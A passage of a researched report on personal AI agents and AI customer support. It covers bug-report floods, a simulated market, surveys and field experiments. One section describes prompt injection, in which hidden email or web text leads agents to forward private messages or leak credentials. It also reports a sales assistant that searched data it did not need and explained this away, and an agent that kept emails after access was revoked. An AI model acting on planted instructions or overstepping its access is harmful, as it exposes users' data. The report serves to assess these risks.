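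The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, which removed the financial reason to send junk reports. The junk largely stopped, but the total number of reports rose, and by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that nearly every report now used AI and that most were very good. Better models are the likely explanation, since they let people find real flaws as easily as they had once invented them. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

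The maintainers' work grew even though the reports got better. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to its 2024 level, but the team received five times as many reports, so it had to look into about 25 a month that turned out not to be vulnerabilities, up from five. Real vulnerabilities take even longer, because somebody has to write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory for each one. Stenberg wrote in an email of 18 May 2026 that 18 reports had arrived on one day that month, as many as in two months two years earlier. Later that month, he wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he was spending almost all his days on reports and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

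The curl project stopped accepting reports for the month of July. The maintainers feared a surge when they reopened in August, but only seven reports came in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability, and the following week was quiet too (Stenberg's emails of August 2026). People had evidently not saved up their reports during the break. Some may have lost interest or moved on to another project, which would mean that part of the volume existed only because reports were so easy to send. The lull did not last, however, and Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where outsiders can help to assess them. Stenberg explains how to take part in *Scrutinize our assessments*.

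The maintainers can't treat the reports as spam, because a filter that threw away AI-assisted reports would also throw away reports of real flaws. A researcher at Anthropic found one of those 22 flaws with the company's code scanner and reported it on 15 September. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own program on a user's machine.

curl isn't a restaurant, and people, not agents, appear to have submitted most of these reports. But the counts show that a recipient can be overwhelmed while the messages are getting better. A voice agent that never misheard a date would still take up the host's time, and if it worked that well, more people would use it.

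### When there aren't enough places

In the earlier example of 200 people who want a restaurant's 40 tables, the advantage of having an agent shrinks as more people get one. If everyone books by hand, each person has a one-in-five chance. If 50 of them get agents that always reach the booking page first, those 50 have a four-in-five chance and the other 150 have none. When 100 people have agents, each one's chance falls to two in five. When all 200 have them, the chance is back to one in five, and everyone is paying for an agent.

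In such a race, the first people to get an agent benefit most. Later users buy one mainly to avoid being shut out. The booking site has to handle far more requests, because agents can check for cancellations day and night.

Real agents don't always win, and no published figures show how many people without agents have lost out.

The measures an organisation takes to protect itself can also harm people who don't use agents. In 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had responded by making requests harder to submit. Fees and compulsory in-person appointments especially discourage poor people and those who struggle with technology.

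### Do other customers pay for the savings?

Agents could also harm people who don't have one by causing prices to rise. Many firms advertise a low price and make up the difference with charges that an attentive customer can avoid. Customers who forget to avoid these charges subsidise those who remember. If agents start cancelling the charges for half of a firm's customers, the firm may raise its basic price, and customers without agents would then pay both the higher price and the charges.

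*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested this in a simulated car rental market. Language models played 200 renters and six rental companies. Each contract had a daily rate of about $70 and two avoidable charges: up to $15 for returning the car without refuelling, and up to $12 for an extra that the company had already ticked on the form. An assistant could cancel the extra online, but only the renter could fill the tank. After the market had run for a while, half of the renters received assistants. A tenth never got one, and the researchers tracked their spending.

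They ran each market several times with the same renters and random events, varying whether there were assistants and whether companies could change their terms. The differences between runs therefore show the effects of the assistants and of the companies' response.

Over thirty markets, renters with an assistant that could act for them spent $13.70 less a day when the companies could not respond. When the companies could respond, the saving shrank to $8.70. About $5 of that $8.70 came from cheaper bills. The other $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to finish a booking and had to pay $120 for taxis. Renters without assistants failed to finish a booking on about 15% of days, which almost never happened with assistants.

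The companies raised their daily rates by $4.40 on average. But they also cut or dropped the charges, and dropping a charge removes it for every renter. Renters without assistants spent 38 cents a day more, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 cents less to $1.30 more. That range includes zero, so the simulation didn't show that they paid more. The researchers had forecast an increase of $3.60 a day, using a simpler model without language models.

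This result depended on running more than ten markets. In the first ten, renters without assistants paid $1.71 more, a small burden but just enough to be statistically distinguishable from zero. In the next twenty, they paid 28 cents less.

Whether a burden appears depends on how the companies set their charges. In the forecasting model, renters without assistants paid $12.70 a day in avoidable charges before assistants arrived, and companies recovered much of their lost income by raising the daily rate. When Huang and Xiao instead had a second family of language models play every role, those charges came to only a few dollars and soon disappeared, and renters without assistants saved $4.70 a day. In the main simulation, renters without assistants had also paid $12.70 a day before assistants arrived, yet they faced almost no burden, so high charges produce a burden only if the companies keep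 them.

The simulated renters opened the small print on more than 80% of days, whereas when real shoppers were tracked, between 0.1% and 1% opened a software licence. The renters often read about a charge and then failed to cancel it in time. Companies might have more to gain from keeping the charges with real customers, who mostly don't read the small print.

The renters also did not compete for the last car. Those who ended the day without a car had failed to complete a booking, so the result does not apply to a restaurant with 40 tables and 200 would-be diners. It also does not cover phone queues, where a person without an agent can lose half an hour even if every price stays the same.

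## What openings do they give to fraud and attack?

Criminals have reason to hijack an agent that can read its user's inbox and pay with the user's card, and to imitate one that phones strangers all day. The evidence on hijacked personal agents comes almost entirely from tests, but fake customer service numbers, AI-assisted scams and a manipulated support tool have already harmed real people.

### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

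The agents that cancelled a flight or deleted hundreds of emails did so without an attacker. In a prompt injection, an outsider causes the unwanted action by planting text or speech that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model on 1 September, gives the example of an email with a hidden request to forward the last month's internal messages to a certain address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent has to read that email too, and if the attack works, it forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user and can send the same email to a thousand people.

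The attack is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one long text. Developers can mark which part came from whom and train the model to follow only the user's instructions, but this learned behavior sometimes fails. An ordinary mail program doesn't have this weakness because it only displays the words. George Chalhoub of University College London said in Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

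Even booking a restaurant exposes an agent to a lot of text written by strangers, such as the restaurant's website, its reviews and the confirmation email. On the phone, the agent also hears whatever the other side says or plays while it is on hold. In the simulated electricity calls, some voice agents answered a television in the caller's room. The broadcast was not an attack, but an agent that mistakes a television for the caller could also follow instructions planted in a broadcast.

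### How often the attacks work

Gray Swan, a security company, holds public contests in which people try to hijack agents, then builds a benchmark from attacks that worked on several models. The edition in Anthropic's report has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks aimed at irreversible harm, such as stealing private data or making payments. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1. The rate was 9.2% for the best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. The comparison isn't quite even, because Gray Swan tested Claude without its defences against injection but with filters meant for other dangers, and tested the rival models as their makers offer them to the public.

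*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the model's robustness to indirect injection, in which malicious instructions arrive in a web page or an email, at 97.13%. At that rate, about one attack in 35 works. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic ran its own test, which was closer to what a personal agent does. It placed attacks in 110 simulated browsing tasks and tried each ten times, with and without two safeguards. One program inspects incoming content and another checks actions before they take effect, much like the pair Instinct's founder described.

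| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, attacks written for an older model | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Browser, attacks written for an older model | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Operating a computer by its screen, attacker that adapts | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, stronger attacker that adapts | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

*Share of attempts that succeeded, from Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1. The last two tests used only the program that inspects what comes in.*

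In the browser, the 29 successful attempts against the unprotected Fable 5.1 occurred in ten of the 110 tasks. An attack that worked did so in about three attempts out of ten, and a criminal who found one could put it on many pages. Anthropic's software hands some requests that its filters flag to an earlier Claude model, and 21 of the 29 successes came after such a switch.

No attack succeeded with both safeguards on, but that doesn't prove the true rate is zero. If attacks of this quality worked in 2.7% of browsing tasks, a test of 110 tasks would still show no successes about one time in twenty.

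Testing new attacks can also change the measured success rate. Anthropic developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and warns in its report that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September report, which covers 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, the rate for the same model was 4.8%, though the filters around it may also have differed.

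The attacker in the coding test was a program that had practised on the same 40 tasks and got 200 attempts at each. Few criminals have that much opportunity, and booking a table is a different task from writing software. An earlier version of the program succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 when it was operating a computer through its screen. Still, the 12.80% result shows that an attacker who can keep adjusting may get past current safeguards far more often than the browser figures suggest.

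Newer models seem harder to hijack. VentureBeat reported in June that attackers had hijacked a browser agent running Opus 4.8 31% of the time before safeguards were applied, though on different tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November. But OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, and PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes successful attacks on models from every provider it tested, in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor works in AI security, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses.

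Tests of finished products have found more basic problems. Since 1995, browsers have followed a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. An AI browser can read every site its user is logged in to, so an instruction planted on one page may get the agent to copy data from another site. University of Washington researchers found this weakness in four of the seven AI browsers they tested in early 2026, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). The security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, into leaking login details, according to Mascellino's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026). Both findings come from researchers' demonstrations, not from thefts from customers.

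The risk to agents that make phone calls is much harder to judge. Anthropic's report has no figures for voice agents, and VentureBeat's comparison found no published prompt injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models.

### Fake customer service numbers

An AI agent can phone a scammer even if nobody has tampered with it. *The surprising new way scammers are fooling Google and cheating travelers* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes how criminals break into the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and publish documents there with false phone numbers for airlines and hotels. The sites' administrators don't notice the documents, but Google's software finds them. AI Overview and AI Mode, the Google features that answer searches in prose, then present the numbers as official.

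Marcia Hannon was trying to change flights to Geneva for six travellers in their seventies and eighties. The phone number on their Swiss International Air Lines tickets was disconnected, and the airline's chat queue still had 47 people ahead of Hannon after more than an hour. Hannon then called a number that Google displayed, and a man answered at once. He sent a card payment authorisation form with the Swiss logo, which Hannon signed. A merchant with no connection to the airline then tried to charge the card $4,500, but American Express flagged the charge as suspicious and stopped it. Other travellers who came to Couch-Friedman had lost thousands of dollars, and banks and card companies now refund such losses less often.

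Hannon dialled the number personally, and there appears to be no documented case of an AI agent dialling one of these numbers. But it could easily happen, because an agent that looks up numbers on the web, as Muse can, may read the same search results. Hannon's one warning sign was that somebody picked up immediately although the airline was evidently overwhelmed. An agent whose task is to reach a human could take that quick answer as success.

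An agent could wait in the chat queue all day and check every number against the company's own website, which a hurried traveller might not do. It is unclear whether Muse and its rivals do so. Gemini's approval step for payment details also helps, because someone posing as an airline employee would have to deceive the user too. But users might still approve a fraudulent charge, as Hannon did after speaking to the thief directly, and they might be less suspicious of a request that came from their own assistant during an errand they had asked for.

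### What an agent may tell a stranger

To book or change anything, an agent has to give out some information about its user and judge how much to share. Suppose an agent phones a dentist to move an appointment and explains that the patient is in Lisbon until the 14th, when the receptionist needs only a new date. If the number wasn't really the dentist's, a stranger now knows that the patient's flat is empty. Google's limits on sharing health, payment and account details may not cover travel dates.

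The injection tests measure what an agent does after someone has planted an instruction. They don't measure what it would tell a friendly stranger who kept asking, and there seem to be no solid figures on that for agents that make phone calls.

The nearest evidence comes from Reco, a security vendor that tested a sales assistant on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. The testers put a false internal note into one customer's record. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Fable and had instructions to treat the contents of such records purely as data. While drafting a routine follow-up message, it still looked up another company's deals. It told the user this was to avoid a clash with an existing deal, which most employees would probably have accepted. The assistant looked up data it didn't need, but the test did not show it passing that data to an outsider.

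Attackers can also target the logins an agent holds. NHIMG lists a 2026 flaw in Muse involving an undocumented setting. Through it, malicious software already on the user's computer could take over the agent, steal its login credentials and use whatever access the user had given it. NHIMG lists the flaw under breaches "seen in the wild" but names no victim.

An agent can keep a user's data after being disconnected. Claire Vo, who was testing Instinct, cut off its access to her Google account and still received a summary of her inbox from it hours later, The AI Downside reported. According to the bot, it had stored the emails in plain text for later searches. The summary shows that Instinct kept the copies it had already made, not that it went on reading new mail. Another tester, Peter Yang, said the agent would not delete his Gmail records until the company added a tool for it, which it did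 after public complaints. In Instinct's terms, the company also claims a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store and modify users' material and to train its models on it. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the concerns seriously.

No one has reported a theft of these copies. But an inbox is full of messages from other people, who never agreed to let Instinct keep them and never had an account they could disconnect.

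### Honest and fraudulent callers sound alike

Criminals use AI to clone voices, fake video endorsements and send convincing messages to more people. The FBI has received more than 22,000 complaints that mention AI (Huffman 2026, *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*). American consumers have lost close to $1 billion to such fraud (Sohail 2026, *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals*), including more than $632 million to investment scams in 2025 (Chowdhury 2026, *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million*). Reported losses to scams of every kind reached a record $15.9 billion (Fortune 2026, *'What a fool I was'*).

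None of these totals counts calls with artificial voices separately. The AI figures also include fake videos and written messages, so they don't show how much phone fraud relies on a cloned voice. They probably also miss many cases, because victims who believed a cloned voice was real have no reason to mention AI in a complaint. Other estimates are higher. In *AI-powered scams cost Americans billions; here's why it could get worse*, Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen (2026) report losses in the billions and say older adults suffer most.

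Few of these frauds need a personal agent, but personal agents matter here because they make artificial voices on the phone normal. Until recently, a business that heard one could assume the call was a sales pitch or a scam and hang up.

Some invented numbers show how this defence weakens. Suppose a shop gets 20 calls a month from artificial voices, 18 of them fraudulent. Hanging up on all of them blocks 18 frauds and loses two customers. Then personal agents become popular and add 180 honest calls, while the number of fraudulent ones stays the same. Hanging up still blocks 18 frauds but now loses 182 customers. It is worthwhile only when

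share of fraudulent calls × loss from a fraudulent call > share of honest calls × value of an honest call

At first, hanging up saves a shop money if a fraudulent call costs it more than a ninth of what an honest call is worth. Later, a fraudulent call must cost about ten times what an honest one is worth before hanging up saves money. Many shops will therefore stop hanging up, and all 18 fraudulent callers will reach somebody.

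AI assistants also give fraudsters an excuse for sounding artificial and not knowing basic details. A hotel receptionist would be suspicious of a "guest" who sounded artificial and couldn't answer a simple question about the booking, but a caller that claims to be the guest's AI assistant has an explanation for both. If the receptionist then confirms the dates, a stranger knows where and when the guest will be staying. This is a prediction, and no such fraud on a hotel seems to be on record. But the Korean recruiter who took a call from an applicant's assistant had little way of knowing whether the applicant had sent it, and still said the interview could be rescheduled.

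Huffman's advice to consumers is to place the call themselves. Hanging up and ringing back defeats a cloned voice, but only if the number is right, and the travellers in Couch-Friedman's cases got theirs from Google. For a restaurant that wants to verify a booking, ringing back means a second call, to a user who chose an agent to avoid the phone. (A later section covers schemes that let an agent prove whom it works for.)

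### The support tool that gave away Instagram accounts

A company's own agent has to deal with anyone who contacts it, including people who lie about who they are. CX Today notes that companies may let support agents issue refunds and credits or change account details. The company loses money if a fraudster talks the agent into an undeserved refund, but if the fraudster gets it to change account details, the loss falls on a customer who took no part in the conversation.

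Thousands of Instagram users may have lost control of their accounts in spring 2026. Meta had introduced an AI-assisted tool called High Touch Support for people who couldn't get into their accounts. Attackers asked it to link their own email address to someone else's account, and it let them reset the password. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and of the Space Force's chief master sergeant. The hackers also claimed to have taken short account names with an alleged resale value of more than half a million dollars. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also names the cosmetics chain Sephora as a victim.

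The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the start of the breach to 17 April. Meta discovered it more than six weeks later, on 31 May, when instructions were already circulating on the messaging service Telegram. The filing lists 20,225 people affected, an average of about 460 a day over that period. SecurityWeek explains that the true number may be lower because some of the people who reset a password may have been the real owners. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone, were safe. In accounts without it, the intruders could have read private messages, so the breach may also have exposed people who had written to the owners.

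Meta and outside researchers explain the failure differently. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code that should have compared the email address with the one on file. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and just as easy to trick. NHIMG's analysis attributes the failure to the bot's reasoning, because the bot accepted a code sent to the new address as proof of ownership. Such a code proves only that a person can read mail at that address, which the attacker had supplied.

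If Meta is right, nobody had to persuade the model of anything. A model better at spotting suspicious requests might have refused some of them, but a simple check that the two addresses matched would have stopped them all. The gym's booking system had a similar gap when it let an agent cancel a stranger's place. But Meta's defence of the tool is generous, because human staff who sent hundreds of reset links a day to unfamiliar addresses might have started to talk about it, while a bot normally handles each conversation without information from the others.

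Meta switched the tool off on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the owners of affected accounts prove who they were. According to the Maine filing, it notified users on 19 June, nearly three weeks later.

A fraudster can also keep calling until a support agent makes a mistake. In the electricity-company test, the agents followed the identity-check rule in 99% of calls. If a fraudster had an independent 1% chance on each call, 69 calls would give roughly even odds of getting through at least once. The real chance could be higher, because a fraudster chooses words likely to make the agent fail. With an AI caller, the 69 calls would cost very little.

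## Do people accept AI customer support?

Most people who contact a support line only want a refund or a new delivery date, and the company decides whether an AI agent or a person answers them. One common claim is that people hate AI support. *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) quotes a Californian, Carmen Smith, who told CNBC that. Another common claim is that people don't mind AI support as long as it works. Twilio (2025), which sells technology for such agents, concluded from its own survey that consumers value "effective and fast resolutions above all else".

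Both claims mix up five things that researchers measure in different ways.

| Measure | How to find out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Ask people which they would rather have | The answer costs nothing, and people may be thinking of an old chatbot |
| Choice | Offer both and count | The result depends on how long the wait for a person is |
| Satisfaction | Ask customers afterwards | Customers who hung up rarely answer |
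| Resolution | Check whether the problem is gone, or whether the customer makes contact again | Someone who has given up doesn't make contact again |
| Giving up | Count customers who hang up, leave the chat or stop using the service | Some leave because they already have their answer |

The five can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people ring an airline, and 70 of them would rather talk to a person. The wait for a person is 40 minutes, so 60 choose the support agent. Ten of the 60 hang up. The agent solves the problem for 35 of the other 50, and five more wrongly believe that it has, so 40 give a good rating. The airline can truthfully report that 80% of customers who finished a call with the agent were satisfied, while a critic can point out that 70% of callers wanted a person and that the agent solved only 58% of the problems people brought to it.

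The five mistaken customers are realistic. In the simulated electricity calls, more than half of the calls that the caller considered settled had failed.

### What people say in surveys

Gartner (2024), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that 64% would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. This is the survey figure people quote most often, but it predates most of today's support agents.

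Newer surveys still find that most people prefer a person, but the size of the majority varies with the question. AnswerConnect's *AI is transforming the customer experience, but what do real customers think* (2026) reports that 85% prefer a person and 31% would hang up. In Twilio's survey, 69% preferred real people, yet 72% would pick an AI agent if it were guaranteed to solve the issue faster. At least 41% of respondents must have given both answers, which means they prefer a person but care more about a faster solution. Real customers have to guess whether an AI agent will be faster, because no company can guarantee it. Each sponsor's headline figure also suits its business, since AnswerConnect sells call answering by humans.

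Customer Experience Dive's *Consumers prefer talking to people in customer service* reports a YouGov survey for the software company Pegasystems in which 46% of respondents said that AI-powered customer service "rarely" or "never" leads to a successful outcome, and only 2% wanted to deal exclusively with AI chatbots. The 2% figure understates acceptance of chatbots, because it excludes people who like a chatbot for tracking parcels but want a person for a disputed bill.

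Other surveys measure people's experience with AI customer service. To support the word "hate", Small's article cites Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025), which found that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. That is almost four times the rate for AI in general, but it also means that about four in five saw some benefit.

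Gartner (2026) asked customers about their most recent contact with a company. Only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant, although 49% said they would have been willing to if the company had provided one. Gartner attributes the gap to bad past experiences, and only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. But the wording of the question suggests that some of these customers had no chatbot to use, which would also explain part of the gap.

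Half of the same customers said that dealing with a company is easier when it uses generative AI, but 87% said that such a company must also let them reach a human, according to Gartner. They were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT for their problem as the company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022 (Gartner's release of July 2026). People choose ChatGPT themselves, and its maker gains nothing by keeping them away from the company's staff. ChatGPT can't issue a refund, though, so many of them still have to contact the company.

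In June 2026, The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* reported a Johns Hopkins University poll in which more than 73% of American adults wanted a legal right to deal with a real person. The question covered medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, although the headline is about customer support. Someone may reasonably demand a human judge and still be happy for software to find a lost parcel.

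| Survey | Whom it asked | The sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|
| Twilio | 4,800 consumers in 15 countries, August to October 2025 | Sells technology for AI agents |
| Qualtrics | More than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries, according to ContentGrip's *AI isn’t fixing customer experience yet, and marketers are losing loyalty*; published October 2025 | Sells software that measures customer experience |
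| YouGov for Pegasystems | More than 4,700 consumers in North America and Britain; published February 2026 | Sells customer service software |
| Gartner | 3,566 private and business customers, February and March 2026 | Sells research and advice to companies |
| AnswerConnect | 6,000 people, polled by OnePoll; published May 2026 | Sells call answering by humans |
| Johns Hopkins | 2,122 American adults; published June 2026 | University |

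Twilio also reports that satisfaction is rising quickly. It found that 45% of consumers who had last dealt with an AI agent more than three months earlier were satisfied, compared with 67% of those who had dealt with one more recently. Agents may well have improved, but the figures would look like this even if they hadn't, because people go back after a good experience and stay away after a bad one, which leaves more dissatisfied people in the older group.

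### What people choose when they can have either

A large experiment that offered a real choice was in hiring, not customer support. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that handled about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent that introduced itself as an AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made all the hiring decisions.

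Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI. In the AI's interviews, 5% of applicants ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and the agent had technical trouble in 7%. Applicants found the AI less natural than a recruiter but were about equally likely to recommend the firm to a friend. A smaller share reported gender discrimination with the AI (3.3%) than with a recruiter (6.0%).

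The AI in the experiment did well on choice, satisfaction and how often applicants gave up. That is enough to reject the general claim that people hate talking to machines, but it doesn't show that customers would choose an AI support agent. Most of these applicants expected AI to benefit them, and those with lower test scores chose it more often. The AI also had an easier job, because it asked questions from a guide, while a support agent has to find out what went wrong and fix it.

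The 5% who left is also far below the 31% who told AnswerConnect that they would hang up. Part of the difference is probably that people threaten to hang up more often than they do it. But someone who wants a job has a strong reason to stay on the line, and a customer with a small complaint may not think it worth the trouble. (Businesses that receive calls from personal agents hang up too, as an earlier section described.)

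### A field experiment on Alibaba's support chats

The best evidence on actual customer support comes from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that the company ran there in August 2024. The data cover 647 support workers and 680,676 chats, including two weeks of chats from before the experiment for comparison.

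Alibaba randomly gave 302 of the workers a support agent built on a large language model. The other 345 kept answering every chat themselves. The agent took only standard issues, which made up about 6% of chats, while the worker watched and could take over at any time. A monitoring program also handed a chat to the worker when the issue was beyond the agent or the customer became frustrated. Customers could rate the service from one to five afterwards, and Alibaba recorded whether they contacted support again about the same issue within seven days.

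On the standard issues, the agent shortened chats by 16.8% on average. Customers did not come back measurably more or less often, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points. On all other chats, ratings for the workers who had an agent rose by 0.09 points relative to their colleagues' ratings. These workers had more attention to spare for those chats and switched away from them less often.

The average rating across all chats did not change significantly, because chats without the agent far outnumbered those with it. A manager who looked only at that average would have missed that customers who dealt with the agent minded it a good deal.

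Wang and colleagues then grouped the agent's 11,069 chats by how they ended. They compared each chat with a similar one that a worker without an agent had handled from start to finish.

| How the chat went | Chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished it alone | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Program handed it over because the issue was too hard | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
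| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Program handed it over because the customer was frustrated | 954 | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

*Differences from similar chats handled entirely by a worker.*

The first row is hard to reconcile with the claim that people don't mind AI if it works. Customers whose chats the agent finished alone were done in about a third of the usual time and came back no more often than other customers, yet they gave ratings 0.86 points lower. When the agent couldn't resolve an issue and a person took over, customers were as satisfied as if they had dealt with a person throughout. If we weight the rows by their number of chats and count the second row as zero, the chats that the agent finished alone account for about two-thirds of the total drop in ratings.

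This breakdown is less certain than the main result because Alibaba could randomly assign workers but not how their chats ended. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, such as the issue and the customer's history, but they couldn't tell which customers in the human-only chats would have become frustrated with an AI agent.

The first row may also include customers who gave up. If a customer left before a person took over, the chat would presumably count as finished by the agent, even though the problem was unsolved. That customer would have reason to leave a poor rating and might never come back. Only 17% of all chats received a rating, though the share was similar for workers with and without an agent.

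The workers were partly responsible for the low ratings in the last row. When they took over chats with frustrated customers, they replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages, and were less active in asking questions and offering solutions than in other handovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers already saw these chats as lost. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier and kept up their effort, and the ratings fell by less.

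The agent is now more than two years old, and a model from late 2026 would probably solve more problems and write better, so the size of the drop may not apply today. There is little comparable evidence for phone support. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which voice AI reduced complaints in some cases, but when it failed to recognise speech, more customers went to human staff and were left worse off.

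### Why would a solved problem get a low rating?

Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the way the agent communicated, and other research makes that plausible. Vivek Astvansh analysed more than 500,000 customer interactions and found that human staff followed and mirrored the customer's language better than chatbots did, according to McGill University's *Despite rapid rise of AI chatbots in customer service, customers prefer human* (2025).

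Making the agent chattier doesn't seem to help. In an experiment in *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), 386 people read a service dialogue in which the AI either made small talk or kept to business. Average satisfaction was 4.91 with small talk and 5.79 without. The participants were judging a script, not trying to solve a problem of their own, but someone waiting for a refund is unlikely to have more patience for small talk.

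AI support agents also seem to be polite enough. Qualtrics' *The future of customer service* (2026) asked 7,001 consumers in seven countries to rate their latest contact with customer service. AI tied for the highest friendliness score of any channel, at 4.41, but scored 4.08 for understanding the problem, below the average of 4.16 across all channels.

Customers whose issue was resolved gave an average of 4.44 for understanding, and those whose issue was not gave 2.78. That gap is about twenty times as large as the one between AI and the average channel. Some of it must be hindsight, because a customer who leaves without a refund is unlikely to say that the agent understood. Still, the Qualtrics figures support a weaker version of the second claim: people mind AI support much less when it works. The Alibaba ratings suggest that many would still have preferred a person.

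AI can also help without talking to the customer. In early 2024, Alibaba tested an assistant for human staff with 5,940 workers in their first year, across about 2.56 million chats. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that service became faster and customers rated it higher overall. The weaker workers gained most, while the best ones got worse. The two trials differ too much to compare their ratings directly, but they fit the idea that customers object more to being left alone with a machine than to a company's use of AI.

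Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 support workers and more than 250,000 conversations. According to Wang and colleagues, AI assistance sped up replies and improved customers' mood in some chats, but it did poorly when the company had to make up for an earlier failure.

### What happens when people know

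Customers can only object to a machine if they recognise it. About three-quarters of consumers told Twilio that they could tell immediately, but 90% failed to identify AI-generated voice clips correctly. In the same survey, 76% wanted an AI agent to identify itself at the start of a conversation, according to a later guide by Twilio. (A later section covers the legal duties to do so.)

The classic experiment on disclosure predates language-model agents. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines versus Humans*, studied tightly scripted calls offering loan renewals to more than 6,200 customers, whom a company had randomly assigned to a chatbot or a human caller. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when it did not disclose that it was a chatbot. Disclosing this before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79.7%, according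 to the published version, *Machines vs. Humans*.

Customers judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic once they knew it was AI, although its abilities were the same. The drop was smaller if the disclosure came late in the call or the customer already had experience with AI. Far more people have that experience in 2026, which is a reason to expect a weaker effect.

A newer experiment, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), found a weaker effect. In calls to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform, disclosing that the caller was a chatbot lowered the response rate by about 11%. The drivers may have cared less about who was calling because they needed the work. Neither experiment involved customer support. A customer whose parcel is missing has something to lose by refusing to talk to a chatbot, unlike someone who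 gets an unwanted sales call.

The best recent result for a disclosed AI agent comes from a company that sells one. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared the sales agent Javo, which introduced itself as an AI, with the human chat staff of 20 websites between May and September 2026. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26% bought, booked or left a qualified enquiry, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Satisfaction was 4.42 out of five for Javo and 4.43 for the human staff.

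Tannenbaum runs the company, and nobody outside it reviewed the statistics. The plan also sets the largest acceptable shortfall in sales at 10%, while the results use 7%, though Javo meets both limits. A more basic problem is that visitors saw whether they would get a person or an AI before they wrote anything. People who dislike AI could leave the chat window closed and so be left out of the satisfaction score, an option that support customers often don't have.

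Experiments on debt collection give conflicting results. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were much less effective than humans at getting borrowers to pay. Switching to human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, AI collectors that did not disclose that they were AI and displayed an emotion suited to the situation outperformed human workers by 49% to 94%.

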